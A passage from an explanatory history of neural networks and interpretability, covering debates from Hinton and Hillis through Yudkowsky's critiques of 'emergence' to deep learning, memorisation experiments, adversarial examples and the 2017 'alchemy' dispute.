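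These properties help with the task because a network that represents generation can treat "father" as one generation up for everybody instead of storing each case. This also explains why such a network could correctly infer some relationships that Hinton had left out of its training. Generation is the kind of intermediate concept that Minsky feared distributed networks would fail to form, although two small families hardly test his claim about large problems. Hinton had the advantage of knowing the family trees, so he could guess which properties to look for.

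In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to distinguish the sonar echo of a metal cylinder on the sea floor from that of a similarly shaped rock. By examining the weights and the responses of the hidden units, they could connect the units with features of the echo, such as its range of frequencies and the way it began and died away. The networks sorted the echoes in a similar way to trained human listeners. Gorman and Sejnowski used real signals and had not put the answer into the data themselves, whereas Hinton in a sense had. But they still needed existing knowledge of acoustics to recognise what they found.

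In 1995, Berkeley and several colleagues trained a network on a set of simple arguments, some valid and some not, that the philosopher William Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen had devised for a network to classify. They plotted how active each hidden unit became for every argument. The activity fell into separate bands, and the researchers could name something that the arguments within a band had in common. The network had become sensitive to an argument's main connective (such as "if" or "or"), as expected from the task. More surprisingly, it had developed what Berkeley calls rules, many of them close to the textbook rules of deduction.

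That result fits poorly with the idea that a network's procedure must be unlike anything a person could state. It also suggests a partial answer to the worry about calculators, because there may be only a few ways to do some tasks, and a network and a person would then be likely to find similar ones. Berkeley suggested training many networks on the same task and looking for properties that all of them detect, which psychologists could then test on people. But he acknowledged that the proposal depends on a reliable way to find out what hidden units respond to, which he called a controversial and problematic issue, citing McCloskey. Each of these studies used a small network on a narrow task, and the researchers already knew much about what a solution should contain.

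## The dispute over building intelligence without understanding it, 1988–2010

Hinton, Berkeley and their colleagues wanted to know what their networks had learned. Others thought builders could manage without this knowledge, and some doubted anyone could ever have it. The mystical-complexity view combines both attitudes, holding that intelligence is too complex to understand and will arise by itself from a large enough tangle of parts. There is a serious case for this view, although it sounds like an excuse for not thinking.

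Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, so producing intelligence does not require understanding it. Researchers had spent decades trying to write down the principles of thought, and their programs still worked only on narrow problems. Some systems follow very simple rules, yet nobody can predict their behaviour without running them. If the brain is such a system, a theory of intelligence short enough for a person to use may not exist. A builder who connects a vast number of simple parts, lets them adapt and keeps whatever works might still succeed, as evolution did. The number of parts matters because some behaviour appears only in large groups, just as a whirlpool needs far more than three water molecules.

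Intelligence might be impossible to understand and also very unlikely to arise by itself, so one can accept half of this case without the other. Danny Hillis and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave some of the most careful arguments for building intelligence with little understanding of it, but each accepted much less than the whole case.

### Hillis on how much a builder needs to know

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) started from snowflakes and whirlpools. Their shapes follow from the forces between water molecules, although nobody would guess the shapes from those forces. He wrote that it would be convenient if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons in the same way. A builder could then add artificial neurons until the network reached a critical mass and began to think.

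He called this "a seductive idea" because it promised intelligence without the long work of understanding it. He rejected it as a plan because a builder could not learn from the notion of emergence how to construct such a system or why it would work. He suspected that some people liked the idea because it was obscure and left "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". They could believe that thought has physical causes and still deny that science could explain it.

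Hillis estimated how much information an intelligent machine would have to store. He noted that people seem to memorise less than 100 bits per second. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know about 42 billion bits at the age of twenty. He knew of no evidence that anyone retains more than a few bits per second, which would lower the total to roughly a billion. He settled on that figure, give or take a factor of 100. Turing had given the same figure in 1950. Hillis conceded that the estimate would have to be much higher if the brain stores images directly, because the eyes send the brain more than a million times as much information.

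He also guessed that a machine would have to read its memory at about 10¹¹ bits per second, roughly the speed of the Connection Machine, a computer he had designed with 65,536 processors working at once. He admitted that the match was "not entirely coincidence".

The size of a system does not determine its design, so Hillis also asked how much a builder has to understand. One of his examples was a simulation of fluids in which the particles all have the same mass and speed, move along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules are quite different, but conserving energy and the number of particles is enough to produce realistic whirlpools and turbulence. The physicists did not need to know the forces between molecules, but they knew a lot about fluids, which helped them decide what to leave out.

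His other example was a program that bred sorting programs, each a pattern of comparisons and exchanges for putting numbers in order. Programs that sorted accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive and to combine their instructions with those of other survivors, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations in a population of hundreds of thousands, he had very efficient programs but did not understand in detail how they worked. If the simulation had failed, he wrote, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it".

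Sorting is an unusually favourable case because a builder can check the result completely without understanding it, whereas nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence. If a fixed pattern of comparisons correctly orders every list of sixteen zeros and ones, it will correctly order any sixteen numbers. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists of zeros and ones, so a computer can try them all.

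Hillis did not expect emergence alone to produce intelligence. He told a story, which he asked readers not to take as a theory, about apes that imitated one another's cries. Catchy "songs" spread from ape to ape. Some came to fit particular moods or activities, so an ape that listened could learn that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes with better memories for songs did better, and songs that carried useful information spread further. In the story, the songs became human knowledge and symbolic thought, and the apes became the humans whose brains sustain them.

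In Hillis's terms, an artificial network would likewise provide only the ape, and people would have to teach it the songs. This agrees with much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, since thinking happens in symbols that the network implements. But it leaves open whether anyone needs to understand the network. Hillis thought a builder would probably need to understand some of its principles but might not need the details. He added that hope motivated him more than the probability of success.

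He was more confident in Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, an interview from October 2016. His machine had increased the number of artificial neurons by a factor of perhaps 10,000 but still had too few by a factor of a thousand or a million. Once people had large enough machines and enough data, he said, networks worked well with almost exactly the algorithms of the 1950s and 1960s: "It just required more neurons." He left out backpropagation, without which more hidden units would have helped little. He also limited the claim mainly to recognition, the effortless kind of intelligence that people probably share with animals.

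### Loosemore and the gap between parts and whole

Hillis thought a builder might make a lot of progress with a few principles. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) gave a reason to doubt this. He described systems of many similar, fairly simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some freeze soon after the start. A few show orderly large-scale patterns, but no known mathematics seems able to derive these patterns from the elements' rules.

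He used the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. If only three cells are on, in a horizontal row, the middle one has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each and turn off, while the cells just above and below the middle have three each and turn on. The row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

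Anyone can work this out by hand. But the game also contains "gliders", small patterns that move across the grid, and "guns" that fire one glider after another. Loosemore maintained that no formula will ever produce a complete list of such patterns from the game's rules.

He thought the same gap would defeat people who design minds. They decide what a mind should do as a whole, such as reasoning correctly about probabilities, and then build that behaviour into the parts, but nothing guarantees that the whole will behave like the parts. The full system may fail even if a small demonstration runs well, just as flat tiles can fit a small patch of a gently curved surface but not the whole surface.

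Loosemore published a fuller version of the argument in 2007. As a remedy, he proposed that researchers build many different systems, vary the local mechanisms systematically and measure what each system does as a whole. He expected that some necessary mechanisms might make no sense at the level of thought. In his view, nobody could deduce such mechanisms beforehand or explain afterwards why they worked.

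This supports the claim that intelligence is hard to understand, but not the claim that it will arise by itself. Loosemore himself holds that most systems of tangled parts produce chaos or nothing, so building a larger one is unlikely to produce intelligence unless somebody searches for the right kind.

One reader objected that the same argument would rule out ordinary programming. Turing showed that no general method can determine what every program will do, yet programmers still write programs that work. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether every starting pattern in the Game of Life will die out, but enthusiasts have built working computers inside the game from gliders whose behaviour they understand. People can understand a particular design without a method that works for all designs, especially if the design was chosen for being understandable.

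Loosemore answered in 2008 that his claim was empirical, not about what is computable. He said that in every serious proposal for an intelligent system, the parts depend on one another in tangled, non-linear ways, at least when the system's development is included. Such systems usually behave in ways that nobody can derive. Trained neural networks fit this description well. But a claim about what usually happens cannot show that intelligence is beyond understanding.

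He also warned that if he was right, researchers would never see clear evidence of it. They would keep blaming their slow progress on not having done enough work, as he thought they had for fifty years. The warning may have been accurate, but someone with a mistaken theory could explain the lack of clear evidence in the same way.

People can also understand how a program works without being able to predict its results. The designers of a program that searches for plans cannot say which plan it will find, but they know how it searches and why its answer is likely to be good. Loosemore's argument depends on a stronger kind of ignorance, in which the designers cannot say why the method works at all.

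### A word that fits every outcome

Hillis had complained that emergence gives a builder no guidance, and Yudkowsky turned a similar complaint into a general test for explanations. In *The Futility of Emergence*, from August 2007, he objected to people who say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. On the usual definition, everything larger than a quark is emergent, including a market crash. He suggested replacing "emergence" with "magic" and asking whether the new sentence leads anyone to expect something different. If it does not, the word added only a feeling of understanding.

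He did not object to the verb "emerges". Someone may say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because there is a detailed model of those interactions for others to examine. Hillis's whirlpools also meet this standard, but the idea that a network will start to think at some critical mass does not, at least until somebody says how large the mass is and how to connect the parts.

*Say Not "Complexity"*, also from 2007, applies the test to another word. Yudkowsky had asked a young man named Marcello, later his colleague, how an AI might discover for itself the kind of trick that solves a Rubik's Cube. Marcello said the AI would need complexity. Yudkowsky replied that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass", and Marcello saw that he had to think about how the discovery might happen.

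The phrase comes from probability theory. The probabilities a person gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Suppose a researcher makes a network ten times larger, and its test score could rise, stay the same or fall. Someone with a definite theory might give these outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone who says only that ability is emergent can accommodate all three and has no reason to favour any, which amounts to giving each a probability of a third. If the score rises, the result supports the theory by 0.8 to 0.33, or 2.4 to 1. If it stays the same, the result counts against the theory by 3.3 to 1. Only the person with the theory risked being wrong, so the result can't teach the other person whether they were right.

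Yudkowsky and Marcello made a habit of saying "magic" whenever they reached something they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y". The word reminded them that they still had work to do, which "complexity" might have let them forget.

Critics thought he had attacked a careless use of "emergence", a useful word. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon, because it implies that consciousness arises from simpler things that lack it. Other readers observed that the word excludes central control. For example, a traffic jam is emergent in this sense if it arises from many drivers braking in response to one another, but not if it has one obvious cause, such as an accident.

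The critics have a point, since Yudkowsky overstated his case when he treated the word "emergent" as meaningless. Someone who calls intelligence emergent is denying that a single part of the brain does all the thinking. But this is little help in building intelligence, because it rules out almost no possible networks.

In 1994 the biologist Francis Crick distinguished a mystical meaning of "emergent" from a scientific one. In the mystical meaning, nobody can understand the behaviour of the whole from its parts, even in principle. In the scientific meaning, the whole may differ from the simple sum of its parts, but one can in principle understand its behaviour from the parts and how they interact. The mystical-complexity view requires the first meaning, but the nine-number network and the whirlpool are examples of the second, so they cannot support that view.

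### Five proposals and a bird

Yudkowsky's most direct attack, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008), begins with a conversation he had with a man without technical training. Yudkowsky had heard parts of the same conversation from professionals too. The man praises neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, not about the thing itself, so it cannot be what makes a network work.

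The nine-number network, for example, computed the same function before and after readers saw the table that explained it. Ignorance of how a network works cannot make it succeed or fail, so the doubt that networks will work needs some further reason. Yudkowsky used this principle against people who think intelligence is inherently impenetrable. He argued that they mistake their own lack of understanding for a discovery about intelligence.

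He then listed five proposals for building AI:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms available.
2. Wait until the internet is so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
4. Scan a human brain finely enough to duplicate it part by part.
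5. Use an immense amount of computing power to evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

All five let someone believe in success without knowing how intelligence works. Yudkowsky compared this to imagining that one could hit the problem with a very big rock. An acquaintance of his insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as people were willing to pay.

He wrote that such a belief is "not necessarily false" and that two of the five proposals, 4 and 5, would eventually work with enough time and resources, even if evolving an AI took a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He did not explain why he singled out these two, but a plausible reason is that neither requires knowing what matters for intelligence. An exact copy of a brain keeps whatever matters, and evolution repeated on a large enough scale can be expected to find it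 again, whereas someone who matches only the brain's speed needs luck to get everything else right.

In the dialogue, the man says that people should copy the brain because it is the one thing known to work. Yudkowsky replies that someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will find it hard to build a flying machine. They need a concept of lift, the upward force of the air on a wing, to see how something unlike a bird could fly. He made a similar comparison in a 2005 message that Loosemore quotes, saying that researchers can use probability theory and the theory of rational choice to measure the power of an intelligence, much as engineers measure lift, and that this helps them build one but does not tell them how.

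The comparison challenges the third premise of the argument from the brain, that an artificial network can reproduce whatever matters for intelligence. Without a theory, a builder does not know which features of the brain to reproduce. Only later did researchers test experimentally how closely artificial networks resemble brains.

The history of flight does not entirely support Yudkowsky, however. As one of his later critics pointed out, the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke made it rise. They had seen fabric float upwards over a fire, and they could make up for their wrong theory by trial and error because a balloon was easy to test and the result was clear. People who train networks can also test each attempt, using the loss function. This test can replace a theory only to the extent that a good score on the training task reflects the ability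 they want.

### Grounds for hope and grounds for safety

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* makes two claims that later readers often treated as one. The first is that people who cannot say how their method would produce intelligence have no right to expect that it will. Yudkowsky compared them to alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances but could not have explained why any of it should lead to gold. The connectionists criticised symbolic programs for not being parallel, fuzzy or emergent enough. He wrote that they never asked how logical deductions were supposed to add up to intelligence, because someone could have asked them the same about their networks.

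This was a claim about what the evidence at the time justified people in believing, so new evidence could change that without any new theory. If networks improved steadily at one task after another as they grew, builders would have some reason to expect further improvement, just as sailors had reason to rely on the compass before anyone could explain magnetism.

The other claim is about safety. Yudkowsky said that even if someone built an AI without understanding it, they would have no basis for predicting a good outcome: "For all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans." Getting the system to work would not answer this worry, because an opaque system that works may be dangerous rather than merely useless.

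He had distinguished the two claims in his messages to Loosemore three years earlier. He would not call it completely futile to build something without knowing what one is doing, "because some technology does get built that way". But he had given up "blind exploration" because he wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI that would be reliably safe and benevolent.

Loosemore agreed that a system nobody can analyse comes without guarantees. He argued that if every AGI that works is complex in his sense, an absolute guarantee of friendliness is impossible and looking for one is a waste of time, although there might be weaker indications that a system is safe. Yudkowsky saw the lack of a guarantee as a reason not to build such systems, while Loosemore thought any other kind of AGI might be impossible. Their disagreement thus depended on whether an understandable design for general intelligence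 exists, and neither of them had such a design.

### Ordinary mathematics, marketed as a mystery

Yudkowsky did not think neural networks were mysterious in themselves. In another 2008 essay he described them as systems that adjust their numbers by following a slope towards better performance. He thought backpropagation was simple in hindsight, and was astonished that it took seventeen years to get from Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron to a version of the method in 1974. He complained that enthusiasts had left out the calculus and advertised networks as a revolt against logic, order and central control.

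He even called networks easier to analyse than the typical logic program. When someone types "Human(Socrates)" into such a program, most of the meaning stays in that person's head, and the computer manipulates a label. A trained network holds more of the meaning inside the machine, where a researcher can examine it. This is nearly the opposite of Minsky's complaint that networks are opaque. Both can be right, because a researcher can inspect a network's numbers without understanding them.

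Yudkowsky also attacked a popular argument for neural networks, that logical AI had failed and so intelligence must need the opposite approach. The argument works only if there are just two approaches. If there are more, the failure of one does not show which of the others will succeed. Bayesian networks, for example, represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. They have many connected parts and can learn from data, yet their methods follow from the axioms of probability. A neural network also need not be opaque. He had seen a robot that learned to run in about a minute under the control of some twenty artificial neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the robot's builders knew exactly how the network operated.

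A network's limits are also a matter of ordinary mathematics. One reader of the essay claimed, without a proof, that even a network with many layers could not solve Minsky and Papert's problem of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, unless it had about as many layers as the retina has points. In fact, far fewer layers are enough. The network first marks every pair of active points that are next to each other. In each round after that, it also marks any two points that are both already paired with some third point. The length of path that the marks cover doubles every round, so twenty rounds are enough for a million points. Each round takes only a couple of layers, though the number of units would be enormous. This does not show that training would find these weights, and Yudkowsky doubted that the networks of the time were well suited to the task.

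### Details, insight and evolution

Some readers of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* doubted that there was any great insight to find. One wrote that the universe "doesn't have to be kind", so some problems may never be solved by insight. This reader argued that there are only so many short programs and most long ones cannot be compressed, so AI might take a lot of adjustment that nobody can explain.

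There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that much shorter than itself. Von Neumann conjectured that the wiring of the visual brain may be the simplest description of what it does. If so, the brain is one of the many objects without a short description. But the counting argument applies to strings picked at random, and sentences, photographs and most useful programs are far from random. The argument does not show whether intelligence has a short description.

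Another commenter, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, made a more practical objection. He was presumably the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The commenter wrote that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that people can master them only by mastering the details. He argued that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often such insights come and how many AI would need, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that one should first ask whether compact insights about intelligence exist, and only then whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time.

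That is a fair distinction, but it does not remove the objection. A theory that takes two centuries to find does not help someone choosing a research method now. Yudkowsky also did not show that a compact theory exists. His examples of stars, chemistry and life, which seemed mysterious until scientists explained them, give some reason for optimism. In 2025, people still disagreed about whether intelligence can be understood even in principle.

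One reader made a different complaint, that Yudkowsky was attacking positions serious researchers had abandoned. The reader said "neural networks" had for a time been a loose name for statistical learning, and researchers had since turned to statistical learning openly. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He admired that work because its practitioners could often say, at least in the abstract, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. He was mainly criticizing people who still set out to build general intelligence, many of whom, he thought, believed that mysterious algorithms could work. This narrows his attack considerably. It also suggests that he would accept partial understanding, in which a builder knows what kind of pattern a method can find without knowing every step it takes to find it.

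Evolution is the hardest case for anyone who says that builders must understand intelligence, because it produced intelligent beings without any understanding. Yudkowsky accepted this when he granted that the fifth proposal would work, but he replied that evolution had needed an immense amount of time and a whole planet. He thought that people working without insight would not be as limited as evolution, but would still find everything difficult and tedious.

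One commenter thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how slow evolution is. If organisms copy themselves, improvements must come from random mutations, which become more likely to do harm as the organism gets better. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents that have survived, so a child can differ greatly from either parent and still be, on average, about as fit. The commenter estimated that this speeds up evolution by roughly the square root of the genome's length, which would be a factor of 100 for a genome with 10,000 positions. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution had actually taken on Earth, and that he had not yet reconciled the commenter's calculation with other work on evolution's speed limits.

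Neither of them considered how much less computation a different blind search might need. Gradient descent works without understanding, as evolution does, but it calculates which way to change every weight instead of relying on lucky mutations. If it could find intelligent networks with a feasible amount of computation, the concession about evolution would also apply to the first proposal on the list, provided that "neural network algorithms" includes training.

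### Did Yudkowsky predict that networks would fail?

Neural networks later achieved far more than almost anyone had expected in 2008, and people began to argue about what Yudkowsky had predicted. By then he was well known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, and his critics wanted to know how far to trust his judgement.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he was no fan of neurons, and he made fun of people who still thought of neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years without general intelligence. He granted that two of his five proposals would work, but not running neural networks on a very large computer. In his comparison with flight, the builder needs a theory to get off the ground, not just to fly safely. He later agreed on Lex Fridman's podcast that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong. In a 2023 talk he described modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable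 matrices that people nudge until they start working, and guessed that something smarter than humanity might be no more than two breakthroughs away.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the 2008 passages criticise the reasons people gave for believing in networks, and that a belief can be true even if most of the people who hold it do so for bad reasons. When the man in the dialogue says that networks solve problems, Yudkowsky does not deny it, but says that it is bad not to know how they do it. His 2005 remark that some technology does get built blindly fits this reading. The defenders admitted that he had misjudged the timing, but so had nearly everyone else. In 2008, networks were good at little beyond reading handwritten digits.

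Two of the other defences are weaker. One person wondered whether Yudkowsky meant only that running a fixed algorithm on a bigger machine would fail, not that training a bigger network would. But he had explained backpropagation, the usual training method, only weeks before. Another suggested he might have believed in networks privately and kept quiet because he thought them dangerous. Nothing he wrote could count against this, so it fails the test he applied to "emergence".

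The same test poses a problem for the defence as a whole. Yudkowsky gave no date or probability, and if his essays are compatible with both the success and the failure of neural networks, he deserves no credit for predicting either. The most natural reading is that he did not expect networks to reach general intelligence without a theory, but did not say it was impossible. He underestimated how far people could get by experiment, as the critic who brought up the Montgolfier brothers argued.

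*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* broadens the criticism. Its author had the impression that Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career followed "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technological trajectories and risks", and thought newcomers to the field should know about his mistakes as well as his contributions. This is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's forecasts simply because they are his, but it has less bearing on his claim about safety, which readers can assess without trusting him as a forecaster.

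## Deep learning succeeds before it is explained, 2012–2019

When Yudkowsky made fun of neural networks in 2008, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to win ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as specific as dog breeds. A program gets five guesses for each photograph and fails if none is right. Their entry failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. On photographs from the 2010 contest, their network failed on 17.0 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for an earlier method that used hand-designed image features.

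The winners used backpropagation, as researchers had since the 1980s, to train about 60 million weights, but they had over a million labelled photographs and much faster chips. They had good reasons for some of their choices. For example, their network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small sets of weights all over the image, because a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. But they had no theory of how many layers to use, so they tried removing some and kept them when the results got worse. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski said in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) that anyone who claimed to understand this network would need some understanding of all 60 million numbers.

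The board game Go was a harder test, because it has far too many positions for a program to search them all. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner from a given position, so its search could skip most of the possibilities. The networks learned first from thousands of expert games, then from games AlphaGo played against versions of itself. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0, a feat experts had thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

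One of AlphaGo's creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". He meant this partly as praise, since the moves were better than his own. His team understood the search and the training procedure, but could not have written down how the trained networks judged positions.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that builders must understand a skill before they can produce it. They are weaker evidence where nobody can check the result. A game of Go has a winner and ImageNet's images are labeled, so the builders could tell an improvement from a mistake without knowing what had caused it, much as Hillis could with his sorting programs.

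### Networks that can memorise anything

A good score on the training examples is worth little if the network fails on new ones. The standard theory of machine learning gives conditions under which the two scores must be close. Take a single classifier, chosen in advance, and test it on m examples drawn independently from the same source. The probability that its error rate on these examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). If training can choose among N classifiers, the probability that any of them is so misleading is at most N times as large. Setting this probability to a small value δ and solving for ε gives

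ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 50,000 examples, a million classifiers and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 1.3 percentage points. This limit is lower when there are fewer classifiers to choose from, because a smaller set is less likely to contain one that fits the examples by luck. Real networks have weights that vary continuously, so theorists replace ln N with other measures of a network's capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers it can produce.

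Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether such restraint explains the success of deep networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks in the same way. There was now nothing to learn, and the researchers expected training to stall or at least slow down a lot. But the networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the real ones. The results below come from training without any of the usual measures against overfitting, which is learning the accidents of the training examples:

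| Network | Number of weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

A larger network, trained on a million ImageNet images with labels assigned at random from 1,000 categories, matched 95.20 per cent of those labels. The fit was perfect only on the smaller collection.

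If a network can fit every possible labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes, then N is at least 10^50,000 and the formula allows a gap of about 1.07. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless.

Training managed to fit random labellings, which would almost certainly have been out of reach if gradient descent could find only a few of the functions that a network could compute. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain why networks do well on new images either. Two common ones are weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Using both raised the convolutional network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain but a small part of the total.

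Memorising is surprisingly cheap. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any n different examples, each made of d numbers, any answers at all. It works as follows:

1. Use d weights to combine the numbers in each example into a single total, chosen so that no two examples have the same total. Line the examples up in order of their totals.
2. Give each of n hidden units its own bias, so that the first unit is active for every example, the second for all but the first example, and so on. The last unit is active only for the last example.
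3. Set the n output weights in order. The first makes the first example's answer right. The second corrects the second example without disturbing the first, because the second unit is off there. The rest follow in the same way.

For CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, this takes 103,072 weights. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the experiment rules out explanations of generalisation based on the architecture alone, but it does not suggest that networks generalise badly. A better explanation has to include the data, the size of the learned weights or how training arrives at one solution rather than another. The table supports this, since its two networks have nearly the same number of weights and both fit the real labels perfectly, yet one classifies 86 per cent of new images correctly and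 the other 52 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues pointed to one way training itself might lead to a good solution. Suppose a network has two weights, gives the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and is trained on one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. The weights 2 and 0 fit this example, as do 5 and −3. But gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally, because both inputs are equal, and ends at 1 and 1. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. For simple, linear networks like this one, gradient descent from zero provably always finds the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares.

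Many researchers therefore suspect that training favours simple solutions and that simple solutions tend to be right. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find a gap in this reasoning. In the older theory, restricting the *choice* of functions provably makes the training score reliable, but no comparable theorem connects the simplicity of a single function with success on new data. In the example, the weights 1 and 1 are wrong if the answer is twice the first input. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues added to the puzzle by describing how a network's error on new examples changes as the network grows. The error first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict, until the network is just large enough to fit the training data. If the network grows further, the error falls again.

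This is what Stein and Raidl later called learning opacity. Builders could test a network on fresh examples and see that it generalised, which gave them grounds for using it on similar data, but the theory that was supposed to predict when a network would generalise did not apply.

### Images that fool a network

A network can score well on a test and still fail on inputs the test did not include. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that people saw no difference. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Training by gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Many of the altered images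 also fooled other networks, including some trained on different photographs.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in 2014. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight of about 0.01 in size. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, always in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.016. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

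Yosinski worked in the opposite direction, starting with television static and adjusting it until a network gave it a label with maximum confidence. Nautilus reports that the result still looked like static to people unless he forced it to resemble a natural photograph.

In 2019 an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that these errors came from real patterns in the images that people do not see, rather than from a fault that better training would remove. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, and then relabelled them with its wrong answers, so that a picture of a cat with invisible changes became an example of "dog". A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that really do help to tell dogs from cats. On this account the network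 had learned something true about the photographs, and people had wrongly assumed that it used the same evidence as they did.

This weakens the case for using networks to explain human vision, and it matters more for deciding whether to trust them. A network that controls a car may encounter a road sign that someone has deliberately altered, and its average score does little to predict how it will respond.

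### The quarrel over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* summarises his charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. This differs from the complaint that nobody can explain a particular network's answer, because someone who could explain every answer from every trained network might still not know how to design the next one.

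One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a widely used step that rescales each unit's activity over a group of training examples to a standard average and spread. It makes deep networks much easier to train, but nobody could convincingly explain why. He also cited cases where training went wrong after trivial changes. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the small numbers are added first. In one case, a change of this sort led gradient descent to a very different solution. Another example was weaker than it had looked, because the failure came from an ordinary software bug. Rahimi and Recht admitted in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

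Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before theorists explained them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought theorists naturally study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has become important. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would succeed, so researchers had abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite evidence that the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

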